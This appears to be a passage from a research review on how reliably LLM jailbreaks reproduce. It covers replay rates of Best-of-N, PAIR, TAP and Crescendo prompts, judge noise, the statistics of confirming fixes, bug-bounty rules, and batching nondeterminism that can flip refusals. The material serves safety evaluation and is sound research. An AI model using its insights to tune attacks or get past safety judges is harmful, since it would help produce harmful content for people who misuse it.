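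The figures for Claude 3 Opus are stronger evidence against the researchers' conclusion when combined. The original search broke 92 percent of the requests, and the kept prompts succeeded in 50 percent of their replays at temperature zero, so they worked without a lucky sample for about 46 percent of all requests. Yet the search at temperature zero also broke about 92 percent. For roughly 45 percent of the requests, then, some copy worked at temperature zero even though the copy from the first search usually did not. The first search had stopped when a lucky sample succeeded, before it reached a more dependable prompt.

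A low replay rate is thus poor evidence that reliable prompts don't exist, because it partly results from stopping at the first success. Hughes and colleagues make a good case that no single alteration works across many requests and that many of their successes were lucky. But their claim that there are no reliable patterns is too strong if it also covers individual prompts, since on the Claude models about half of the kept prompts would succeed nearly every time at temperature zero.

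A prompt that works reliably may do so only in its exact form. The spoken prompts for Gemini 1.5 Flash had an average replay rate of 14.6 percent. When the researchers applied the same alteration to the same recording again, the software produced a file that sounded identical but differed slightly in over half of its sound samples, and the rate fell to 9.7 percent. Adding "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end reduced it to 2.5 percent. Someone who retypes or re-records a jailbreak from memory is therefore testing a different prompt, which may have a different success rate.

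### Hard requests stay hard

Individual prompts often failed on replay, but much the same requests were easy or hard to break in new searches. Hughes and colleagues measured a request's difficulty by the number of copies they had to send before the first success, and ranked the requests that never broke as tied for hardest. They compared the rankings from different runs using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Runs on GPT-4o mini with different seeds had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86.

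These correlations are higher than they may look, because the number of copies needed is a noisy measure of a request's difficulty. If one copy in 100 works, the first success comes within five copies about one time in 20, and takes more than 300 about as often. In the experiment, the numbers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, so about as many requests needed 10 to 100 copies as needed 100 to 1,000. With that spread, noise alone would limit the correlation between two runs to roughly 0.77, even if each request's chance of success per copy stayed the same. This calculation is crude, and the requests tied for last place may have raised the observed correlations a little, but the results are about as consistent as one could expect if each request's difficulty were fixed.

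The order was also similar across models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The main exception was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. This version's correlations with the other models were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the defense seems to have changed which requests were hard as well as how hard they were overall.

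The models were similar mainly in how they ranked requests by difficulty. The number of copies needed for the same request could differ between models by a factor of ten or more. How widely requests vary in difficulty also helps determine how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

On GPT-4o mini, a saved prompt worked in only about a quarter of its replays, but a new search with new copies ranked the requests in nearly the same order. The model's weakness to a given request was therefore more stable than replays of single prompts would suggest.

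### Prompts found by optimization

Some jailbreaks come from optimization, in which a program revises a prompt step by step to make compliance more likely. If the program scores each revision by the model's token probabilities, its choice doesn't depend on one lucky answer, so the final prompt's success rate should fall less on replay. The selection effect returns if the program stops as soon as one sampled answer is harmful, because that answer may have been lucky.

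In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured how models' answers change as an attack optimizes its prompts. They ran five attack methods against four open models on 100 HarmBench requests, stored the prompts from every step, and sampled many answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful).

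The scores formed two or three clusters. Refusals scored below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or beside the point scored about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. Even under the method that improved its prompts most, these clusters stayed in place throughout optimization, which mainly reduced the number of refusals. Among the answers that didn't refuse, the proportion that was harmful hardly changed, except in a Llama 2 model with extra safety training. Beyer and colleagues had expected a different result from a method that directly rewards harmful content, but the pattern was much the same, and they don't know why.

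This is a useful addition to the two-option model, which treats every compliant answer as harmful. The success probability is really a product:

p = (chance of not refusing) × (chance that an answer is harmful if it doesn't refuse)

Optimization mostly raises the first factor, the chance that the model doesn't refuse. If only 40 percent of a model's non-refusing answers to a request are harmful, p can't exceed 0.4. Even a prompt that the model never refused would then fail to produce a harmful answer in most replays, although a tester who counted only refusals would record it as succeeding every time.

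Beyer and colleagues also compared greedy answers with single sampled ones. On average, 16.43 percent of the greedy answers and 14.07 percent of the sampled answers counted as harmful, a difference that could be due to chance (p-value 0.063). Both rates include prompts that never worked, whereas a replay rate covers only prompts that succeeded at least once. Two of the four models also had special defenses. The rates are therefore not evidence that optimized prompts work less reliably when replayed than the prompts Hughes and colleagues found.

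### Known jailbreaks at different temperatures

Studies that test known jailbreaks at different temperatures have found everything from no effect to a tenfold increase in success. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that varying the temperature from 0 to 1.6 made only a marginal difference to some bypasses of reasoning models, whose success rates stayed high.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, got mixed results on Llama 2 7B. They tested fixed jailbreak prompts from three existing methods, covering 50 harmful requests, at temperatures between 0 and 1. The first method's success rate rose from 2 percent (one request) at temperature 0 to 20 percent (ten requests) at temperature 1. The second method's rate stayed between 0 and 18 percent and showed no clear trend, with each difference of two percentage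 points representing a single request.

They also gave the model different system prompts, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role or manner. These prompts described personality traits and had no evident connection to safety. With the first method, success rates at temperature zero ranged from 2 to 58 percent depending on the system prompt, and the range narrowed as the temperature rose. With a third method, success rates were all between 16 and 18 percent at temperature zero, but the range widened at higher temperatures.

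The two-option model can produce both patterns. If refusal leads by 1 under one system prompt and compliance leads by 1 under another, the success probabilities are 0 and 1 at temperature zero but 0.27 and 0.73 at temperature 1, so they converge. If refusal leads by 0.5 under one system prompt and by 3 under the other, both probabilities are 0 at temperature zero but 0.38 and 0.05 at temperature 1, so they diverge. Park and colleagues suggest something similar for the third method, namely that its prompts hold the model to a fixed course under greedy decoding and that sampling weakens this effect.

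This explanation can account for opposite results, so neither supports it much, and testing it would require measuring the score gaps directly. The results do show the risk of judging a jailbreak at a single temperature. A tester who tried the first method only at temperature zero would have missed nine of the ten requests for which it worked at temperature 1. Nguyen and colleagues regard greedy decoding as a useful control but say a safety assessment shouldn't rely on it alone, because it suppresses the variation that occurs under ordinary sampling settings.

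For that method, though, the system prompt mattered more than the temperature. With the jailbreak unchanged and the temperature at zero, describing a conscientious personality in the system prompt raised the success rate from 2 to 58 percent. A replay therefore fairly tests an earlier success only if the tester restores the system prompt along with the jailbreak. Users of a commercial chatbot often can't see its system prompt or tell whether the company has changed it.

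## Demanding ten successes in a row, and the noise added by automated judges

A prompt that succeeds once may fail most of the time afterwards, so one remedy is to count a jailbreak only if it succeeds several times in a row. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, tested such a rule. They had noticed that jailbreak prompts from well-known methods worked in only about five of ten attempts, although the methods' reported success rates were around 80 percent. Both figures can be true, because a method can succeed at least once on 80 percent of requests with prompts that each work half the time.

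Their rule gives each check of a prompt a value r, which is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the values:

result for one prompt = r_1 × r_2 × ... × r_k

The product is 1 only if all k checks find harm. The success rate at k is the share of prompts with a product of 1, so k = 1 gives the ordinary attack success rate. Luo and Gowda instead call an interaction unsafe if even one of several answers is harmful.

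### A test with ten requests

Monteuuis and colleagues used four published attack methods. Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, searches through altered copies of a prompt. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to revise the prompt, and Crescendo spreads the attack over several turns of conversation. The targets were five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: three Llama models, Gemma 3 1B and Granite 4.0 1B. The judges were the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

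The test set had only ten harmful requests, so each request accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate in a single run. Five runs with different seeds give 50 results for each combination of attack, target and judge, so each result accounts for two points. An appendix lists 1,000 requests and 5,000 results, but the discussion of the results refers to ten requests, and nearly all the published rates are even numbers, as they would be with 50 results. A success rate of 86 percent from 50 results has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 93 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the five runs reuse the same requests.

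| Change in the test | Effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 harmful verdicts required, judge at temperature 0.5 | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| From 1 to 10 harmful verdicts required, judge at temperature 0 | None |
| Judge's temperature from 0 to 1 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Target model's temperature from 0 to 1 | Moves by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
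| Different seed for the attack | Moves by at most 20 points in most combinations, and by up to 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |

Crescendo's score at k = 10 fell the most, from 86 percent with the judge at temperature 0 to 32 percent with the judge at temperature 1. The other three methods ranked in the same order (PAIR, then TAP, then Best-of-N) at every value of k.

### Ten verdicts on one answer

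These figures measure whether a jailbreak can be repeated only if the researchers drew ten new answers from the target model, rather than drawing one answer and asking the judge about it ten times. The paper describes the procedure in both ways, but the judge must have labelled the same answer ten times, because the success rate in the second row of the table doesn't fall at all as k rises. The target was sampling at temperature 0.5 in those runs, so ten new answers to one prompt would often have included a refusal, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge.

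Monteuuis and colleagues therefore attribute the whole decline to the judge's randomness. Their abstract is less careful. It describes a drop of up to 30 points when a prompt "needs to succeed on more than one attempt", but each prompt had only one attempt in the checks at this stage. Much of the reported unreliability therefore comes from the judge, and the replays by Hughes and colleagues remain the better evidence on how often a jailbreak works again.

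Llama Guard is itself a language model that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", so the two-option formula applies to it too. If it judges the same answer ten times and "unsafe" leads by 2 each time, all ten verdicts will be "unsafe" only 28 percent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0, all ten will always be "unsafe".

Even a fairly consistent judge can cause large drops in the success rate under this rule. PAIR's success rate fell from 96 percent at k = 1 to 80 percent at k = 10. If every answer counted in the 96 percent had the same chance of being judged harmful on each call, a chance of 98 percent would explain the drop. Crescendo's rate fell from 86 to 32 percent, which would require a chance of about 91 percent.

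The stricter count isn't necessarily a correction, although the researchers regard it as one because they take an answer that passes every check to be truly harmful and one that passes only some to be borderline. A plainly harmful answer that the judge labels harmful 91 percent of the time would fail the ten-verdict test in about six cases out of ten. A majority vote over the same ten calls would label it harmful 99.9 percent of the time. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether 86 or 32 percent is closer to the truth for Crescendo. The researchers also write in the introduction that a randomly sampling judge inflates success rates by up to 54 points, but in their results the sampling judge lowers them.

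The finding about the target's own temperature is weaker than it looks. A change of 18 percentage points is nine results out of 50, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to 10 points. Among eleven combinations, one or two changes of that size would not be surprising even if temperature had no effect, and a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The researchers' advice that papers need not report the target's temperature is too strong, especially because an unchanged average can hide opposite changes in individual requests.

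### When the answers were new

One part of the study did draw a new answer for each check. While searching for jailbreaks, the program was set to keep a prompt after one harmful verdict, or only after five or ten in a row. Prompts that had passed ten checks scored 12 to 30 points higher in the final test at k = 10 than prompts that had passed one.

This is the selection effect from the replay experiments, with a stricter filter. If a tester keeps only prompts that succeed k times in k attempts, the expected success rate on the next attempt is

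E[p^(k+1)] / E[p^k]

In the earlier example with 2 good prompts (p = 0.8) among 98 poor ones (p = 0.02), a prompt that has worked once has an expected success rate of 37 percent. After two successes it is 78 percent, and after ten it is 80 percent. The second success accounts for nearly all of the increase here because a poor prompt rarely succeeds twice. So when someone reports a jailbreak that worked once, trying it one more time can be very informative.

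However, part of the 12 to 30 point gain probably comes from the judge. The same kind of judge selected the prompts and graded the final answers, so the stricter filter would also have favored prompts whose answers that judge was especially sure about.

### A consistent judge can still be wrong

The simplest way to remove a judge's randomness is to set its temperature to 0. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) does this in most of its tests to make them as repeatable as possible. The judge can still make mistakes at that setting. Larsen ran one of his two judges at temperature 0 and the other at its default temperature of 1. The judge at temperature 0 found more flips in the same answers, so other differences between the judges mattered more in this case than the second judge's extra randomness.

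Judges also disagree with one another about the same material. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 63 to 88 percent. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers to the written policy changed 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) gives the harshest assessment of automated judges. It compares the verdicts of four widely used judges with human labels collected for 6,642 answers from four open models under several attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges did little better than guessing. JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

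The title overstates the problem for ordinary tests. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the plain refusals that judges recognize easily. The near-chance results therefore apply to the harder answers that remained. Those answers still matter a great deal for jailbreaks, because attacks that make many attempts search through thousands of answers and stop at the first one a judge flags.

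Schwinn and colleagues adjusted success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the adjustment and the lowest after it. (Hughes and colleagues had read their flagged answers themselves, so this is a warning about automated versions of their test more than about their own figures.)

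Schwinn and colleagues propose collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as broken. If 30 percent of flagged answers are really harmful and the mistakes are independent, one flagged answer gives 30 percent confidence that the model has produced something harmful, and five give 83 percent. But independence is a strong assumption. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks using less common languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases according to a check for refusal phrases and in 2.7 percent according to a stricter judge. They read one model's 50 final answers to such prompts and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A check that looks only for refusal phrases will count such a translation as a success every time, so five flagged answers of this kind are no better evidence than one.

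Adding more judges doesn't reliably help either. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for several kinds of request, judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but consistently disagreed with people.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose that a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of K refusals is

1 − (1 − f)^K

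This is the formula for at least one success in several attempts, with the judge's error rate in place of p. If the judge is wrong 1 percent of the time, a model that always refuses will have the same measured success rates as a model with a real p of 0.01 and a perfect judge. More automated testing with the same judge would not reveal the mistake.

The experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests shows how small a judge's error rate can be and still inflate the share of requests counted as broken. If the informal estimate of 42 percent is right, 29 of the requests never received a harmful answer, yet the check for refusal phrases counted all 29 as broken. A check that is wrong on only 3.7 percent of harmless answers has about an even chance of doing this. The stricter judge counted about four of the 29 as broken, which takes an error rate of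 roughly one in 700. A judge that is right more than 99.8 percent of the time on harmless answers can therefore still raise the headline figure from 42 to 50 percent. These calculations assume the same error rate for every request, and the 42 percent is itself uncertain, so they indicate only the scale of the problem.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If a jailbreak succeeds with probability p = 0.5, 99 percent of the flagged answers are harmful, which is adequate for confirming that the jailbreak works. If p = 0.007, only 39 percent are, so the judge's flags are poor evidence of a jailbreak this weak.

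*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) recommends that people check at least 10 percent of answers in tests of small models. In the paper's own check, the judge and people agreed least on the models with the highest success rates, partly because those models produced many incoherent answers. The judge's stated confidence did not indicate the lower agreement. Checking a random tenth helps find harmful answers that the judge missed. When successes are rare, it makes more sense to read every flagged answer, which is often feasible. If a judge flags 1 percent of 5,000 answers, there are 50 to read.

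### How many attempts a claim needs

Assume now that each attempt draws a new answer and that the labels are correct. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures in a row, equal to 5 percent gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with those failures:

upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By the same reasoning, the lower limit after n successes in a row is 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all with the same result | If all fail, p may be as high as | If all succeed, p may be as low as |
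|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

When a long run of n attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Ten harmful verdicts on one answer still involve only one attempt, so they belong in the first row. Repeats at temperature zero also add little evidence, because most return much the same answer.

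In the table, five successes in a row are enough to show that a probability is above one half. Some statisticians use a stricter convention that allows 2.5 percent for error in each direction, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that this convention requires six.

### Confirming a reported jailbreak

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting safety problems, covers a related kind of attack, in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent. According to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026), these attacks must be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time, but the announcement doesn't give a number of attempts. The program excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

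Ten attempts are a poor test of a 50 percent rule. An attack with p = 0.3 succeeds at least five times in ten in 15 percent of such tests, and one with p = 0.6 falls short in 17 percent. With 100 attempts, the first would almost never reach 50 successes, and the second would do so 98 percent of the time. Five successes in five attempts would also show that an attack meets the rule, but an attack with p = 0.6 would pass that test only about once in 13 sets of five.

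Requiring ten successes in a row is much stricter than a 50 percent rule. A prompt needs p = 0.93 to have an even chance of passing. The rule identifies very dependable prompts, but it is a bad measure of danger because a prompt with p = 0.5 passes only about once in a thousand tests, even though someone who keeps sending it would need only two attempts on average to get a harmful answer.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set a different all-of-ten condition, requiring one prompt to get answers to all ten of its questions about biological and chemical risks. This mainly tests whether a jailbreak works across questions rather than repeatedly on one, but chance still affects the result. A prompt with a 90 percent chance of success on each question would succeed on all ten in a single pass only 35 percent of the time.

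Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that "reliably elicits" forbidden answers across many prompts, but does not specify how often it has to work. The company's disclosure policy asks people who report jailbreaks to give enough detail for Anthropic to replicate them. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks allows graders to raise the rating of an unreliable technique if one of its outputs is dangerous enough, such as a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. That seems right, since an attacker needs to find such a flaw only once.

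Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs, and that developers often grade reports by rubrics they don't publish. They want developers to publish the rubrics. A rubric would be more useful if it also stated how many attempts a report should include and at what temperature, because a reporter who writes only that a prompt "works" could mean anything from one success in 10,000 to ten in ten.

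### Declaring a jailbreak fixed

After a developer changes a model, a few failed attempts can show that a strong jailbreak has become weaker. If the prompt used to work half the time, the chance of five failures in a row without any change would be only 3 percent. But five failures are still compatible with a new p of up to 45 percent, so they don't show that the change stopped the jailbreak.

For weaker jailbreaks, even an improvement is hard to establish. If p was 0.1 before the change, an unchanged model would produce five failures in a row 59 percent of the time, and it takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent. If p was 0.02, it takes 149 failures. A developer who receives a report of one success in one attempt can't rule out an original p of 0.05, and would need 59 failures in a row to conclude that anything has changed. If the reporter found the prompt by searching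 through thousands of others, the original p may be lower still, because the lower limit in the table holds only for a prompt chosen before the test.

How low p must be depends on how often people will send the prompt. If p = 0.01, 1,000 attempts will produce ten harmful answers on average, but a test of 20 attempts has an 82 percent chance of producing only refusals.

The judge can miss harmful answers or wrongly flag refusals, and both mistakes affect these tests. If it flags only 80 percent of harmful answers, 20 attempts without a flag rule out only a p above about 17 percent, instead of 14. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of refusals, a test of 299 attempts has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm even when the fix is perfect. The tester therefore has to read the flagged answers before concluding that the jailbreak still works.

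## Temperature zero: why identical requests still get different answers

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, even under greedy decoding. Anthropic warns developers that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic", and some newer models no longer offer the setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a developer sets.

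The variation comes from rounding. It is usually far too small to affect a refusal, but it can decide the outcome when refusing and complying have almost the same score.

### How the order of addition changes an answer

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives a three-digit example in which 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. The lab repeatedly shuffled and added the same eight numbers and got 102 different totals.

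A model's scores come from very long sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides the work among many cores. It also handles requests from several users at once, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how batch size affects the order of addition. Suppose each request needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. With only one request in the batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits the sum between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work for all the cores, so each core takes a whole request and adds its numbers one after another, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

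In the following example, the sums are the scores of two possible first tokens, and the computer keeps three digits after every step.

| First token | Numbers to add | Exact sum | Request alone, sum split | Request in a batch, sum in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a refusal | 12.3, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 12.42 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| Opens a harmful answer | 12.3, 0.06, −0.04, −0.04 | 12.28 | 12.3 | 12.4 |

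For the refusing token, adding in sequence rounds away each 0.04, while the split sum first combines two of them into 0.08, which is large enough to change the total. The reverse happens for the complying token. So the model refuses when the server processes the request alone and complies when other requests share the batch, even though the prompt, model and temperature are the same.

Real software keeps more digits while it adds, so the example exaggerates the size of the error. A smaller error can still change which token is chosen if the scores are closer. If the refusing token had led by 2, the order of addition would not have changed the choice.

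Greedy decoding makes a close decision more sensitive to rounding than sampling does. In the two-option model, suppose refusal leads by 0.01 and rounding shifts the gap to −0.01. At temperature 1, the chance of compliance moves from 49.75 to 50.25 percent, which no ordinary test would detect. At temperature zero, it jumps from 0 to 100 percent.

### Why the order keeps changing

Identical requests can get different answers because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on other users' traffic. Given the same requests in the same batches, the server would return the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab shows that a common explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for text generation. Generating text normally involves no step whose result depends on which core finishes first, and a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication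 1,000 times returned exactly the same numbers every time.

Many servers store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text comes in again. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that this reuse also changes how the additions are grouped, so a jailbreak sent a second time may go through slightly different arithmetic even on an idle server. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also affect greedy answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

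### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. When the laboratory replaced the standard GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

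The 8 in 1,000 is the share of requests that the server happened to process under conditions that favored "New York City", not the probability that the model assigns to those words. A busier or quieter server might have produced a different share. Similarly, if refusing and complying are nearly tied, a jailbreak's success rate at temperature zero on a hosted model depends partly on traffic, so two batches of attempts on different days may give different rates. At temperature 1, the same jailbreak would work about half the time on both days. When one option is clearly more likely, traffic hardly matters, which is why the prompts that Hughes and colleagues replayed at temperature zero nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

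In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often the batch changes a token. They compared greedy answers from five open models, generated in batches of different sizes, with a reference version that didn't depend on the batch. Where the two texts had been identical up to that point, the next token differed in 0.3 to 1.3 percent of cases. In four of the models, at least 94 percent of these changes involved one of the two highest-scoring tokens. Another token usually scored within half a point of the leader at steps where the token changed, but not at typical stable steps. Most close scores didn't lead to a change, so to catch every change the researchers had to recheck between 15 and 50 percent of all steps, depending on the model.

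They also found that rounding errors in the model's stored calculations didn't build up as the answer went on. The gap between the two versions stayed about the same size until one token differed, and after that they were continuing different texts.

These rates help explain why the wording varies so much more than the decision to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B changed 0.48 percent of its tokens on a set of mathematics problems. If every token had that chance of changing, a 100-token answer would stay the same 62 percent of the time and a 1,000-token answer less than 1 percent of the time. A refusal usually depends on the first few tokens. Over five tokens, the same rate gives a 2.4 percent chance of a change, and the true chance should be much lower for most harmful requests, because the most likely opening tokens are far more probable than the alternatives.

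Xin and colleagues found a similar contrast between wording and substance in school mathematics. They gave two models 1,319 problems under light, medium and heavy server loads, with greedy decoding throughout. The load changed the text of the solution on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama 3.1 70B, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points, so the changed answers roughly cancelled out.

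### The price of repeatable arithmetic

Fixing the order of addition makes a server slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used open program for running models on servers, adopted the idea within two weeks by adding a repeatable mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for the mode's two fastest versions. In the hardest of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in the new mode. The mode is still off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM, another popular serving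 program, has a similar option, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes as a beta feature.

The slowdown can be much greater for large models spread over several GPUs. Xin and colleagues measured waiting times per token at 1.6 to 6.3 times the normal level in SGLang's repeatable mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM's. They avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the fast routines and fixing only the few settings that let the batch affect which routine is used. When they tuned those settings for the traffic, their median waiting times were on average about 8 to 11 percent above normal. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone and then fill every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that the software always uses the same method.

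At least one major developer already uses repeatable arithmetic throughout. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines that give identical results in training and in use, and reports that they add minimal overhead. This repeatability helps safety testers, but its main purposes are debugging and reinforcement learning, where small differences between the training and serving software can make training collapse.

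### Whether batching changes refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, asked if these effects can change whether a model refuses. The paper combines four studies that used greedy decoding and compared a model's answers to the same prompt under different serving conditions. A change in the answer's label counted as a flip. The safety prompts included harmful instructions, jailbreak-style prompts and questions that test for social bias. Questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as a control, to show whether batching affects safety behavior more than other behavior.

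| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does batching change labels? | 31,410 scored answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels changed |
| Do other models behave the same way? | 127,224 records from 15 models | Between 0 and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model |
| Does it matter which requests share a batch? | 14,250 records | No overall effect, but the test could detect only effects of 4.7 points or more |
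| Does the order of addition cause the flips? | 55 suspected flips, run again | 22 flips with standard software, none with batch-independent software |

Most of the apparent safety flips were not real, which weakens the first result's suggestion that safety behavior is more fragile than other behavior. A reviewer read 63 suspected cases and found that the model's behavior had changed in only 17. Many of the rest were refusals in different words that the automated scoring had misread. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16 percent, or one in 600. That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions, so much of the gap between safety and capability may have come from the scoring, since multiple-choice answers are easier to grade than refusals. The correction could also be wrong because it depends on one person's reading.

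The 15 models showed no general difference between the two kinds of prompt: safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Nobody reviewed these flips by hand. If the same share of them were scoring errors, the rate for the most fragile model would fall from 2.39 percent to about 0.6 percent. The kind of safety training made no detectable difference. The best predictor of a model's flips was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because a label can't flip unless the text changes, but developers can still use the rate of text changes as an easy first check.

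The flips also did not lean consistently towards harmful answers. In the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In the study of shared batches, 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction, and Kadadekar calculates that the true share is probably above 75 percent. But the 31 flips come from three conditions that may have flipped many of the same prompts, in which case they are far fewer independent observations. Kadadekar could also confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 percent of cases. The failure to find an overall effect is not very reassuring either, because an effect of 4.7 percentage points would be about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study.

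The clearest evidence about the cause comes from the rerun of 55 suspected flips, which compared standard and batch-independent software using the same GPU, models and prompts. Batching changed the text in 25 cases and the label in 22 with the standard software, but changed no texts or labels with the batch-independent software. Identical texts should get identical labels, so the absence of flips follows from the absence of text changes. Still, the experiment shows that these flips depended on the order of addition.

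In the other 30 cases, the text did not change even with standard software. Kadadekar had chosen all 55 cases because their labels had flipped before, and this is another example of how selected results often fail to recur. Part of the reason may be that the rerun used different hardware and software, which can round differently and change the outcome when two options are nearly tied. The selection also explains why so many of the 25 changed texts changed label, and ordinary prompts would not show such a high share.

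Kadadekar describes the affected prompts as near the boundary between refusing and complying. The study did not measure their score gaps, but the explanation fits what Chu and colleagues found about changed tokens. Rounding also seems unlikely to overturn a decision that wasn't close. The models were small to medium-sized, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Larsen saw labels change on 4.9 to 12.0 percent of requests at temperature zero, but that study used three labels and a judge whose own randomness caused some of the changes.

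### Repeatable refusals and repeatable bypasses

Batch-independent arithmetic makes an answer repeatable without making it safer. In the worked example, software that always splits the sum would refuse every time, and software that always adds in sequence would comply every time. An engineer choosing between them for speed would have no reason to notice that the choice also determines whether the model refuses this prompt. Xin and colleagues saw a harmless version of this effect. Their system gave the same text at every load while its settings stayed fixed, but changing the settings could change the text.

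Repeatable software can even reproduce an answer that was drawn at random. In SGLang and vLLM, a user can fix the seed at temperatures above zero and get the same answer each time. If a jailbreak has a 1 percent chance of working, a report that includes a seed for which it worked would let the developer see the harmful answer on every run and confirm that it occurred and is harmful. Fixing the seed doesn't make the jailbreak stronger, because 100 runs with one seed count as a single attempt, and new seeds would still produce refusals 99 times in 100.

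A developer who tests a fix has to be similarly careful. Suppose a jailbreak works under greedy decoding on a batch-independent server, and the same prompt gets a refusal after the developer changes the model. The change must have caused the refusal, since nothing else varied. But the score gap may have moved only from −0.01 to 0.01. The success rate at temperature zero would then have fallen from 100 percent to zero, while at temperature 1 the jailbreak would still work about half the time.

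## Separating a change of prompt from a fresh draw of the answer

If a search sends each altered copy of a request only once, the results don't show whether a copy succeeded because of the alteration or because of random sampling. If five copies in 100 succeed, every copy may have a 5 percent chance of success, or five copies may work every time and the other 95 never. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) separated these possibilities by sampling many answers to every copy.

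### Many copies and many answers

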